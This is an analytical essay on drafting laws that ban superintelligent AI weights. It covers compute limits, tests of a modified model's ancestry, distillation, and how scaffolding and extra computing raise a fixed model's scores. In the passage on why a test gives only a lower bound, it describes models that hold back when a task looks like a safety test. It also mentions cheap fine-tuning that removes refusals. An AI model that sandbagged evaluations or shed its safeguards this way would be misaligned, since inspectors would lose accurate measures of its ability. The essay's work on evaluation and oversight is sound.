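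Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take 292 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, long enough for someone to discover them through an informant or an electricity bill, but under three days to reach 10²⁴. Epoch AI, a research institute, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. It had identified the buildings for only 15% of them, though its search covered only large facilities.

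All of these methods depend on knowing who trained the weights. If the police find an unlabelled file on a smuggler's drive and cannot match it to a known run, the prosecution has no compute total to offer and must use the capability test or the minister's list. A legislature could reduce the gap by requiring developers to register every large run and letting inspectors seize any capable model that matches no registered run. That would work for confiscation, but courts would be much less willing to imprison someone on a presumption about a file whose origin the defendant could not have known.

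### Lower the limit, revise it or test above it

The simplest answer to algorithmic progress is to start with a lower limit, as MIRI does. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered far more of this year's models than 10²⁶, but it would have to keep falling. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² in about two and a half years. Eventually a single consumer graphics card might be enough, and Barnett thinks compute-based control would probably be infeasible by then. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well as training itself. This would slow the decline in the compute needed, but it would also extend the ban from files and chips to scientific research.

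A legislature could instead revise the limit regularly, but regulators would want to raise it and ban drafters would want to lower it. Epoch AI concludes that regulators using a fixed limit must either handle a large number of models or raise the limit over time. Raising it would keep their workload manageable but weaken a superintelligence ban each year.

The procedure for changing a compute limit also matters. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a limit immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China, the council's first members, would each have a veto. The Senate bill on AI testing would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it. Neither procedure guarantees a quick reduction when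 one is needed.

An Act could avoid the delay with a fixed timetable, such as dividing the limit by six every year. A limit of 10²⁶ would become 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. Developers would know the rule in advance, but the timetable would be wrong if progress sped up or slowed down. Each reduction would also make some legal files illegal, so the Act should give holders time to hand them in or prove they had deleted them.

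The third reply is that regulators should use compute only to pick out potentially risky models, as Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Developers would then have to report and test those models, and the test results, rather than the compute total, would help decide what precautions to require. This deals well with harmless large models, because a developer could keep a model by showing that it was safe.

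This approach works less well for superintelligence if the tests come after training because, as Barnett points out, it could then be infeasible to prove to other states that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted. Testing checkpoints during the run could partly meet this objection. If the law required a test at 10²⁵ FLOP and at every doubling, the company in the earlier example would have to submit its weights on days 3, 5, 10 and 19, and continuing after a failed test would be an offence. The last of those tests would come at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an absolute limit of 10²⁶ would still be useful for stopping a model whose dangerous abilities the testers had missed.

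## When altered weights count as the same object

A thief could exploit a gap in the specimen clause by altering stolen weights before selling them. The buyer's file may differ in every number from a model the minister has listed by name, yet perform the same tasks. The drafter has to decide whether the listing covers the altered file.

The compute test partly settles whether altered weights are still covered, because it counts all the training that led to a file. If a developer used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, the weights stay over the limit after rounding or fine-tuning. Police who find an unlabelled file would therefore need to know which model it came from. The capability test ignores training history, so inspectors would have to test each version separately. Naming a model covers only the specific weights the minister had in mind, unless the statute extends the coverage.

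### What each change does to the numbers

Exact copying preserves every number and every ability, so it raises no question of identity.

Storing weights at lower precision changes nearly all of them slightly. An engineer chooses a short list of allowed values and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the allowed values are 0.05 apart, 0.137 becomes 0.15 and 0.121 becomes 0.10. The model usually loses little ability, but nobody can recover the originals from the rounded numbers. Pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, has a similar effect.

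Fine-tuning also shifts many weights by small amounts, but its effect on ability depends on the training examples, not on how far the weights move. Billions of tokens of worked solutions might make a model a better programmer, while a very short run can stop it refusing dangerous requests. Training a trillion-weight model on a million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the specimen's limit.

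Engineers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small set of add-on weights, often called an adapter. If W is a table of weights with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 10,000 columns. W holds 100 million numbers, and A and B together hold 320,000. An operator can keep the adapter in a separate file or add the product BA into W, which changes all 100 million numbers but gives practically the same answers.

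Sun and colleagues had to consider whether adapters are part of a model or part of the system around it. Under a weight-based ban, anyone holding the original file is already in breach, so the harder case is a dealer who sells only the adapter. The adapter meets the specimen's definition of weights because training set its numbers, but it took little compute to train and cannot work on its own. A drafter who wants to stop people selling adapters has to mention them explicitly.

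Merging combines two models of the same architecture by averaging their weights:

merged w = α × w₁ + (1 − α) × w₂

where α is the first model's share. Simple averaging works best when both models descend from the same original, because separately trained networks arrange their units differently. It can also make a banned file out of two legal ones. If two companies start from the same model, trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each adds 1.5 × 10²⁵, both versions are legal at 9.5 × 10²⁵. The training behind the merged file comes to 1.1 × 10²⁶, although averaging the numbers took almost no computation.

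Distillation copies no numbers at all, because the new model, called the student, learns only from the outputs of the old one, the teacher.

### Why a hash finds only exact copies

Investigators commonly identify files by their hashes. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Identical files always produce the same string, and different files practically never do. An inspectorate could publish the hashes of banned files, and storage companies could search their disks for matches without knowing how the models work.

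The same property makes hashes useless for recognizing altered copies. Changing one weight changes about half the bits of the hash, so comparing hashes does not show whether two files are nearly identical or unrelated. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) lists this among the reasons it is hard to establish a model's origin after its release. Even saving unchanged weights in another file format changes the file's hash, though inspectors could avoid this by hashing the numbers in a fixed order.

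A fixed order does not help if someone rearranges the network itself. A layer with two hidden units might compute

output = v₁f(w₁x) + v₂f(w₂x)

and swapping the two units, with their weights, gives the same sum. A layer of 10,000 units has more than 10³⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible orders, each giving a different file and the same answers. A smuggler could therefore give every customer a unique hash at no cost in quality.

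### Legal definitions of a modified model

The forfeiture clause in ControlAI's UK draft covers "any copy, derivative, or backup" of the weights, and the court must normally order their destruction. The draft does not define "derivative". This is tolerable in a sentencing power because the judge has already heard how the defendant made and used the files. In a possession offence, whether someone goes to prison would depend on that word, and a defendant with a merged or distilled model would have a strong argument that it is too vague.

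The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, passed California's legislature but was vetoed by the governor. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. A fine-tuned copy also counted if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the fine-tuning exceeded that level and cost more than $10 million, the result would have been a new covered model, and the person who fine-tuned it would have been its developer.

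The drafters seem to have mistakenly attached the cost condition to the smaller fine-tunes too. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a derivative nor a new covered model, even though cheap fine-tuning is what a person would use to strip out safeguards. According to thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an earlier version drew the line at 25% of the original model's compute.

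The EU draws a similar line, but it depends on who makes the change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as the same model whatever its provider does to it after the large pretraining run begins. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

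For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff for a modification is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the original. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the cutoff at present. Its guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

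Compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, since removing a model's safeguards can take very little of it. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, propose comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models, with compute and training data as substitutes. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a test that combines compute with other criteria.

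These tests were all designed to decide who is responsible for a modified model, not whether a ban still applies to it. After heavy retraining, it is fair to make the company that did the work document the model and answer for its risks, but the retraining is no reason to exempt the model from a ban. If a ban adopted the EU's test, a laboratory could legalise a listed model by training it more. A behavioural test would have the same flaw, because a trafficker could retrain a model to answer most questions differently while keeping the dangerous ability.

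The repealed US export rule offers better wording. Its note on foreign-made weights, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), covered any that someone had "further trained or modified via post-training techniques", and set no upper limit on the amount of modification. A ban could cover everything made from banned weights by copying, rounding, pruning, further training or merging, plus adapters made for them. It would then also cover a model that keeps learning after release, even though its file changes every day. The inspectorate would need the power to exempt harmless descendants, such as a merged model with a 1% share of banned weights.

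Scher and colleagues mostly avoid having to decide whether altered weights are the same model by regulating the act of training. In MIRI's draft agreement, any further training of an AI that predates the agreement counts as post-training, and parties must prohibit post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded the draft's general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall those files, but governments can still stop people from improving them substantially.

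The limit is 300 times lower than California's threshold for a new model. The largest unmonitored group of chips, 16 H100s, would need about six months to reach it at 40% utilisation. The draft's definitions do not make clear whether successive runs on the same weights count together towards the limit. If they do not, a developer could stay under it by dividing the work into stages, although each stage above 10²² FLOP would need the inspectors' approval.

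Whether a model descends from an older one still matters under this scheme, because developers may use ten times as much training on a new model as they may add to an old one. A developer caught adding 5 × 10²³ FLOP of unapproved training to an old open-weight model might claim to have started from scratch. The run would be illegal either way, but inspectors would need to know the model's ancestry to judge how capable it might be.

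### Testing a file's ancestry

Researchers have published several ancestry tests since 2025, and these tests generally define descent narrowly. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) is typical. It treats a model as derived from another if someone made it by post-training that model or rounding its weights, and as unrelated if someone trained it independently from scratch.

Investigators who have both models' weights can compare them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether two models were trained separately. Hidden units have no natural order, so if the models were trained separately, a copy of one with its hidden units shuffled should resemble the other about as closely as the original does. If the original resembles the other model more closely than 999 shuffled copies do, the probability of that happening by chance is one in a thousand.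 The method confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2-70B. The simple form of the test can fail if someone reorders the hidden units after fine-tuning.

Thakur and Khoury designed a test that survives reordering. Language models consist of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. The program multiplies the table of weights leading out of a block's hidden units by the table leading into them, which gives a square table M in which the order of the units cancels out. Training produces a similar pattern along the diagonal of M in unrelated models too, so the program removes it:

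R = M − (tr(M) ÷ d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The program then compares the two models' R tables block by block. The average score is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones.

The method's scores perfectly separated related from unrelated models in two sets of small networks, one with 52 pairs and the other with 45. The related models included fine-tuned, pruned and rounded copies. In a test on public models, the method distinguished three descendants of Llama 2 from seven independent models with the same architecture. But the language models in the controlled test had only about 30 million weights, and a model with a trillion weights would be roughly 30,000 times larger. The method can also compare only models with the same number of layers and the same width.

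An expert would also struggle to give a jury an error rate. The program calls a model related if it scores higher than every independent model in the comparison. With n independent models, the false-match probability is guaranteed to be at most 1 ÷ (n + 1), or one in eight for the seven in the Llama test. Guaranteeing one in a hundred would take 99 separately trained models of the same shape, and for a closed frontier model there may be none. The expert could still testify that scores near 0 and near 1 are far apart, but only as a judgement, without a calculated probability.

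The score also does not show which model came first. In the earlier example, checkpoint 23 was legal and checkpoint 24 was banned. A customer who lawfully bought checkpoint 23 and fine-tuned it slightly would hold weights that closely match checkpoint 24. Prosecutors would need dated records to show that the customer's file did not come from the banned one. *Witness Overlap* (2026) first screens for related models, then looks for the original within each family.

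Its first stage uses a test, introduced in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), that needs only a model's answers, which is useful when a suspect offers a chatbot but keeps the weights hidden. The investigator sends varied prompts to the suspect model and its possible source, then checks whether their outputs agree more often than the source's outputs agree with those of unrelated models. The test works because fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little. When *Witness Overlap* applied it to 176 models, it missed 14 of 160 descendants and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

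Those results are good for checking one suspected model, but less good for searching the internet. If a million public models included 100 descendants of a banned one, the same rates would give about 91 correct matches and 417 false ones. A match could justify an inspection, but on its own it would be weak evidence that a model descends from the banned one. The false-match rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single error.

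Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, identify related models much as a teacher catches two pupils who share the same unusual mistakes. They find multiple-choice questions that the source model reliably gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model seldom does, then put them to the suspect model. In one example with 40 such questions, a fine-tuned relative kept 39 of the source's answers, while an unrelated model gave the same answer to 10. Across 770 pairs, the method detected 87.8% of related models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test, but a smuggler might well do so.

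Developers could instead plant a watermark, a deliberate pattern in a model's weights or answers. A ban could require one in every registered model, but this would not help with models already released. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey by Lukas and colleagues that found no scheme that reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning.

### Distillation

Ordinary text shows a model in training only which word came next. A teacher can also supply the probability it gives to every alternative, and the developer then trains the student to reduce

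loss = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the teacher's probability for word k and qₖ is the student's. A developer who can see only the teacher's answers can train on the text itself. In either case the student acquires some of the teacher's ability without receiving any of its weights.

Security measures that protect the weight file do little against this. Ten billion tokens of answers, enough for a substantial round of post-training, take up about 40 gigabytes, or 2% of a two-terabyte weight file. A connection that would take six months to leak the weights could carry the answers in under four days. According to AGORA's copy of the US export rule, the secured interface required for faster connections also had to resist "model extraction attacks".

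Ancestry tests based on weights don't link a distilled student to its teacher either. Thakur and Khoury class such students as unrelated to their teachers, and the students scored near zero in their experiments. Tests based on answers might find a resemblance, but two models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same public text. A prosecutor would need evidence of the distillation itself, such as logs of millions of systematic queries or a stored collection of the teacher's answers.

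New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, originally covered distillation by including models trained with a larger frontier model or its output. The smaller model had to have similar capabilities and a compute cost above $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), omits this provision. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes its removal as part of a move towards California's definitions.

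The original wording could not easily be reused in a ban. The web contains so much chatbot text that almost any developer who trains on recent pages uses some model's output. The requirement of similar capabilities would protect most of them, but not a company that reached the same level mainly by its own methods. The export rule avoided this by excluding published data and ignoring small shares of generated text. In a ban, the exception for published data would let a developer publish the teacher model's answers and then train on them freely.

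It would be better to forbid the act of distilling than to treat the student as a copy of the teacher. Under the specimen clause, anyone who runs banned weights to generate training text already commits an offence. A new offence could cover anyone who trains a model on answers they know came from banned weights, including answers stored before the ban began. A developer who unknowingly collected such text from the web would be innocent. The student's legality would depend on the compute and capability tests, so a banned teacher would not make a harmless student illegal.

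This leaves a gap when a student is dangerous but inspectors have not yet tested it. The minister could list the student by name, or a presumption could let inspectors hold any student of a banned teacher until they had tested it. Banning possession of the teacher's answers used as training data would be much harder to defend in an American court. The answers are text that people can read, so the free-speech argument, which is doubtful for weights, would be strong for them.

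## What the same weights can do with tools and more computing

The main objection to using weights as the object of a superintelligence ban is that people can make a model far more capable without changing its weights. Fine-tuning, merging and distillation, by contrast, all produce a new file, which an inspector can at least compare with the old one.

What a deployed AI can do depends on its weights, its scaffolding (the software around the model that gives it memory, planning steps or helper models), the tools it can use, its inference compute (the operations spent running it) and the number of copies working together. A capability test tries one combination of these. If C is the level of performance that a combination reaches, then

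C(w, s₀, c₀, n₀) ≤ max C(w, s, c, n)

where w stands for the weights, s for scaffolding and tools, c for the inference compute each copy gets and n for the number of copies. The left side is the inspector's result with one particular setup. The right side is the best result that anyone could get from the same file. If the gap is wide, weights could pass the test alone and still form part of a superintelligent system.

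The objection mainly affects the capability test in the specimen clause. The result of the compute test is the same whatever tools someone attaches. However, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP depends on a guess about what files below it can do, and that guess has to allow for the tools. A drafter who accepted the objection in full would make the AI system the legal object, as the proposed bans already do.

### How a fixed file gains abilities

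On its own, a language model turns one piece of text into another. Scaffolding is a program that runs this step in a loop. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model writes a command, such as an instruction to run some code. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished.

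Long tasks are difficult because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. A simple program deletes the oldest text when the limit is near, and the model loses what it had worked out. A better program has the model summarize the old text, which engineers call compaction. It may also keep the model's earlier reasoning, which simpler programs delete after each step.

More computing lets the model write out longer reasoning before it answers, or lets many copies attempt the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and someone can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

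1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a task on each try, an inspector who runs it ten times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures. Someone who runs it 500 times has a 99.3% chance of at least one success.

Under the formula, extra copies add little when p is very small. If p is one in ten million, 500 tries have only a 0.005% chance of at least one success. Copies of the same weights also tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so the real gain is smaller than the formula gives. Even when one try succeeds, someone must be able to check the answers to pick out the right one.

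### One set of weights, two scores

The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and how to win. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends partly on how few actions the player takes. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, runs models through two programs called harnesses. The standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

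ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
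| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapter raised the best score from 62.7% to 99.9% while using less computing. On games that both programs solved at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Even with reasoning switched off, the model scored 34 points higher in the adapter than its best result in the standard program, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

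Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup in November 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 100%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score required the adapter.

Earlier models also gained. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of turning on retained reasoning and compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's new score as 38.3%, against an official 7.8%. Those two scores come from different sets of games, so the like-for-like gain is the threefold increase in OpenAI's title.

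Someone other than a model's developer can build its scaffolding. Nvidia researchers raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with a supervisor program that managed its memory, according to SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch report. If they developed the program on ARC Prize's public games, it might do less well on hidden ones.

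These gaps are probably larger than on most other tests, because the games depend heavily on memory and the standard harness deliberately provides little of it. ARC Prize also warns that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world, and does not regard Astra's score as proof of human-level general intelligence. It keeps the standard harness because it thinks a future AI with such intelligence should succeed with it. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. OpenAI's argument matters more for a ban, because a smuggler can run the weights with any harness that works.

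### Sixty hours on HAWK

Skill at puzzle games is far from the ability to overpower a government. Codebreaking is closer, because several proposed bans list hacking or cyberattack among their warning signs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

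Anthropic ran several copies of the model in a sealed computing environment with mathematical software and published research. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this type of cryptography, and mostly gave project management advice. The crucial idea came from two copies working together. One investigated it and rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

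Anthropic did not publish a run in which the same weights worked alone and without tools, so the experiment does not measure how much the scaffolding added. The exchange between the two copies suggests that the number of copies mattered, since one working alone might have dropped the idea, but that is only one episode.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an independent commentary on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack extends well-known tools and invents no fundamentally new mathematics. It calls this particularly concerning because AI is well suited to such work. A defender of weight-based bans could instead take it as a sign that the model is limited to recombining what experts already knew. But if a dangerous result needs only known methods and sustained work, a modest budget for running the model may be enough to produce it.

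### Where the gains level off

Extra reasoning brings diminishing returns. In the standard harness, moving GPT-6 Astra from medium to high effort added 16.2 points, the next step added 4.5 and the last added 3.4. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this flattening as typical. The adapter scores are already close to 100%, so they cannot show where its gains would stop.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) found a similar pattern in the previous year's test, ARC-AGI-2. The main advance of 2025 was the refinement loop, in which software has a model propose an answer, checks it and sends back the errors for another try. One such loop raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. The report concluded that the models' reasoning still depended on what their training had covered.

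Anthropic's other codebreaking results were uneven. Encryption methods usually scramble a message in several rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how strong the full method is. On 13 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, Mythos Preview cut the data an attacker needs from 2⁹⁸ pairs of known messages to fewer than 2³⁰ known messages. On three other widely studied methods, it improved existing attacks by less than a factor of ten. It did not break the full 24 rounds of LEA or the full 10 rounds of AES, the most widely used cipher. These failures may reflect the strength of the ciphers rather than the limits of the weights.

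### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Genuinely solving a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that saw the answers in training can score too high. ARC Prize therefore uses hidden tasks for its headline scores. When a model fails, the cause may be the weights, the scaffolding, the budget or the wording of the request. Elicitation is the effort testers make to rule out the last three.

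Anthropic's work on AES shows how much the wording of a prompt can matter. A researcher built scaffolding that let Claude form and test hypotheses, then asked it to improve on the best known attack. In the first runs, Claude reported that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher then sent a badly typed message saying that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude responded by rewriting its own scaffolding to look for new ideas.

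After that, the researcher gave the model a harder target, AES with seven of its ten rounds, and sent three more substantive prompts. Claude produced about a billion tokens and found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. An inspector who stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model could not improve on published attacks.

A model may also do less careful work when a task looks like a safety test. An inspector who sees only the low score cannot tell whether the model held back or lacks the ability. Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of coding tasks presented as ordinary work, but 25% of the same tasks presented as a test for superintelligence. The second figure would understate its ability by more than a third.

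Inspectors should include tasks that look like ordinary paid work as well as tasks that look like tests, and compare the scores, because a model may hold back only when a task looks like a test. The comparison would not detect a model that held back on both kinds of task.

### Whether the weights limit what tools can add

Defenders of a weight-based ban can reply that scaffolding only brings out what training has put into the weights. The best evidence for this is that similar scaffolding gives different results with different weights. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The two sets of games may not have been identical, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

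The weights must set some limit on what a model can do, because a model with random weights would be useless whatever software surrounded it, but that limit is hard to find. Claude Opus 5 appeared to be limited to about 30% until Nvidia's researchers reached 100% by running it with different software. A test cannot show whether an apparent limit comes from the weights or from the software around them.

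A capable model can also write its own scaffolding. In a third ARC-AGI-3 setup, which let the model run its own code, GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting where patrols would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But the model wrote the tools, so much of the added ability comes from the weights. This makes weights a better legal object than the objection suggests, but also harder to judge from a test with simple tools.

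### Banning weights some way below the danger level

A legislature could account for future tools by setting the legal limit below the level it considers dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that Schedule 1 used ARC-AGI-3, that the danger level was 90%, and that the law banned any weights scoring 70% or more in the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra would be banned at 70.3% and GPT-6 Astra would be legal at 62.7%, although both reach about 100% with the adapter. To ban Claude Opus 5 as well, the limit would have to be 30%, which is 60 points below the danger level.

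Setting the margin requires a forecast of how much ability tools will add, and the gains in these examples range from about 25 to 70 points. They all come from one puzzle test, and nobody knows whether a margin that works for puzzles would work for hacking or biology. A wide margin would ban many models that would never become dangerous. MIRI chose a low compute limit because it thinks setting the limit too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. The same reasoning justifies a wide margin but doesn't determine its size.

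### Testing with the best known tools

Inspectors can narrow the gap by testing the weights with the strongest scaffolding available and a large budget. This would have caught GPT-6 Astra, whose adapter score came out on the day of its release. ARC Prize's twelve runs of that model cost about $358,000 in total. If Schedule 1 contained 20 tasks as hard as breaking HAWK, and inspectors tried each five times at $100,000 a try, the tests would cost $10 million. A government could afford that for a few frontier models a year.

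Checking the answers may be harder to pay for. The HAWK attack ran on a computer, so Anthropic could confirm that it worked. The AES attack needs far too much data to carry out, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. A schedule should favour tasks whose results a computer can check, even though some dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people, can't be tested that way.

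Inspectors also need access to the developers' own scaffolding. The adapter for GPT-6 Astra relies on features that OpenAI built for its own models, and a laboratory may have better programs that it has not released. The UK draft lets inspectors demand access to a system and its tools. A weight-based ban should include the same power and make it an offence to withhold scaffolding that the developer knows would raise the score.

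Even a thorough test covers only the tools that exist at the time. ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 5 at 30% on 24 July 2026, and TechCrunch reported Nvidia's result on 21 August. A certificate based on the best public tools in July would have been out of date within four weeks. Inspectors would have to repeat their tests regularly and whenever someone published a much better tool, so the law would have to require developers to keep their weights available.

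### "Can easily be modified"

The early summary of the US bill by Sanders and Casar also covers systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned abilities. This addresses the objection, because attaching a memory manager to a system presumably modifies it. But the phrase appears only in the part of the definition that compares AI with people. The part about disempowering humanity requires "sufficient capabilities" to plan and carry it out, and does not mention modification.

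In his paper on how governments could lose control of AI, Barnett goes further and counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if anyone could modify it, even with difficulty, to cause such harm or to help develop a system that would. This definition works as a guide to which models nobody should train, but in a criminal statute it would cover almost any capable model, since enough retraining can turn one model into another.

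The word "easily" avoids that problem, but how easy a task is depends on who is doing it. Changing two settings is easy for a company that knows which two to change. Nvidia's researchers managed to write a supervisor program, but most people might not be able to. Finding the HAWK attack took 60 hours and $100,000, which is easy for a state and expensive for a hobbyist. A defendant would argue that the prosecution had chosen its expert after seeing the result.

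American courts might also find the phrase too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges had to imagine a typical version of a crime and then estimate how risky it was. The Court saw no such problem in laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A jury could decide whether a modification was easy if an engineer had made it, but would have to guess if nobody had. A court would examine the wording closely because the penalties include sentences of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

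A drafter could replace "easily" with a budget. For example, the law could ban weights if a team of five qualified engineers could bring them to the Schedule 1 level within 30 days, for less than $1 million, without training a new model from scratch. Inspectors could test this by hiring such a team. The HAWK attack would fall within the budget, and Nvidia's program probably would too. The figures are arbitrary, as all such limits are, but everyone would know them in advance.

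### Limits on computing speed

None of these replies directly restricts inference compute or the number of copies, but limits on computing speed would. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would prohibit speeds above a fixed number of operations a second. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and colleagues, sets the limit at 10¹⁹ operations a second, roughly the full speed of 10,000 H100 chips. Aguirre sets it at 10²⁰, or about 100,000 chips. Both would also require licences at lower speeds, starting at 10¹⁷ under Miotti's plan and 10¹⁸ under Aguirre's.

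A rough calculation shows how much these limits would allow. A model with 10¹² active weights needs about 2 × 10¹² operations to produce a token. Chips running a model often wait for data, so suppose they achieve 10% of their top speed. A cluster at the lower limit would then produce

10¹⁹ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 500,000 tokens a second

If each copy wrote 50 tokens a second, the smaller cluster could run 10,000 copies at once, and a cluster at Aguirre's limit could run 100,000. The HAWK attack took one small group of copies. Claude wrote a billion tokens in its work on AES, and the smaller cluster could write that many in about 33 minutes if the copies could divide the work perfectly. These limits would stop only the largest deployments.

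MIRI's threshold, above which chips would have to be in monitored facilities, is much lower, at 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for a trillion-weight model at 8 bits a weight and, on the same assumptions, could run about 16 copies, which would take around 15 days to write a billion tokens. A small group with the weights could therefore repeat work on the scale of the AES attack without using a monitored facility.

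A speed limit on each site would also be easy to evade by using several sites. Unlike chips that train a model together, copies of a finished model can cooperate by exchanging short text messages over an ordinary internet connection. A fixed speed limit would also weaken over time, because better scaffolding reduces the computing needed, as the 49% saving in tokens on ARC-AGI-3 shows.

Small sites are also hard to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 100 H100s, about where licensing would begin under Miotti's plan, fits inside a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. But if longer reasoning becomes dangerous only with a lot of computing, the danger may be limited to large clusters that inspectors already monitor. A speed limit would help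 in that case but do little against a model that is dangerous at 16 copies, so it works best alongside the ban on weights, as protection against gains that come from scale.

### Leaving the tools unrestricted

A government could try to restrict research on scaffolding. MIRI's draft would restrict research into methods of creating frontier models, but it leaves out prompting, which does not change the parameters. Retained reasoning, compaction and Nvidia's supervisor program seem to fall outside the restriction for the same reason. Under that draft, people could keep improving the tools around permitted models indefinitely.

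There are good reasons for the exclusion. Prompts are instructions written in ordinary language, so a ban on better ones would be almost impossible to enforce and would raise serious free-speech problems. Companies also use the same memory managers for customer service and bookkeeping. Finally, models can write scaffolding themselves, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview did, so a ban on publishing tools would not keep those tools from anyone with a capable model.

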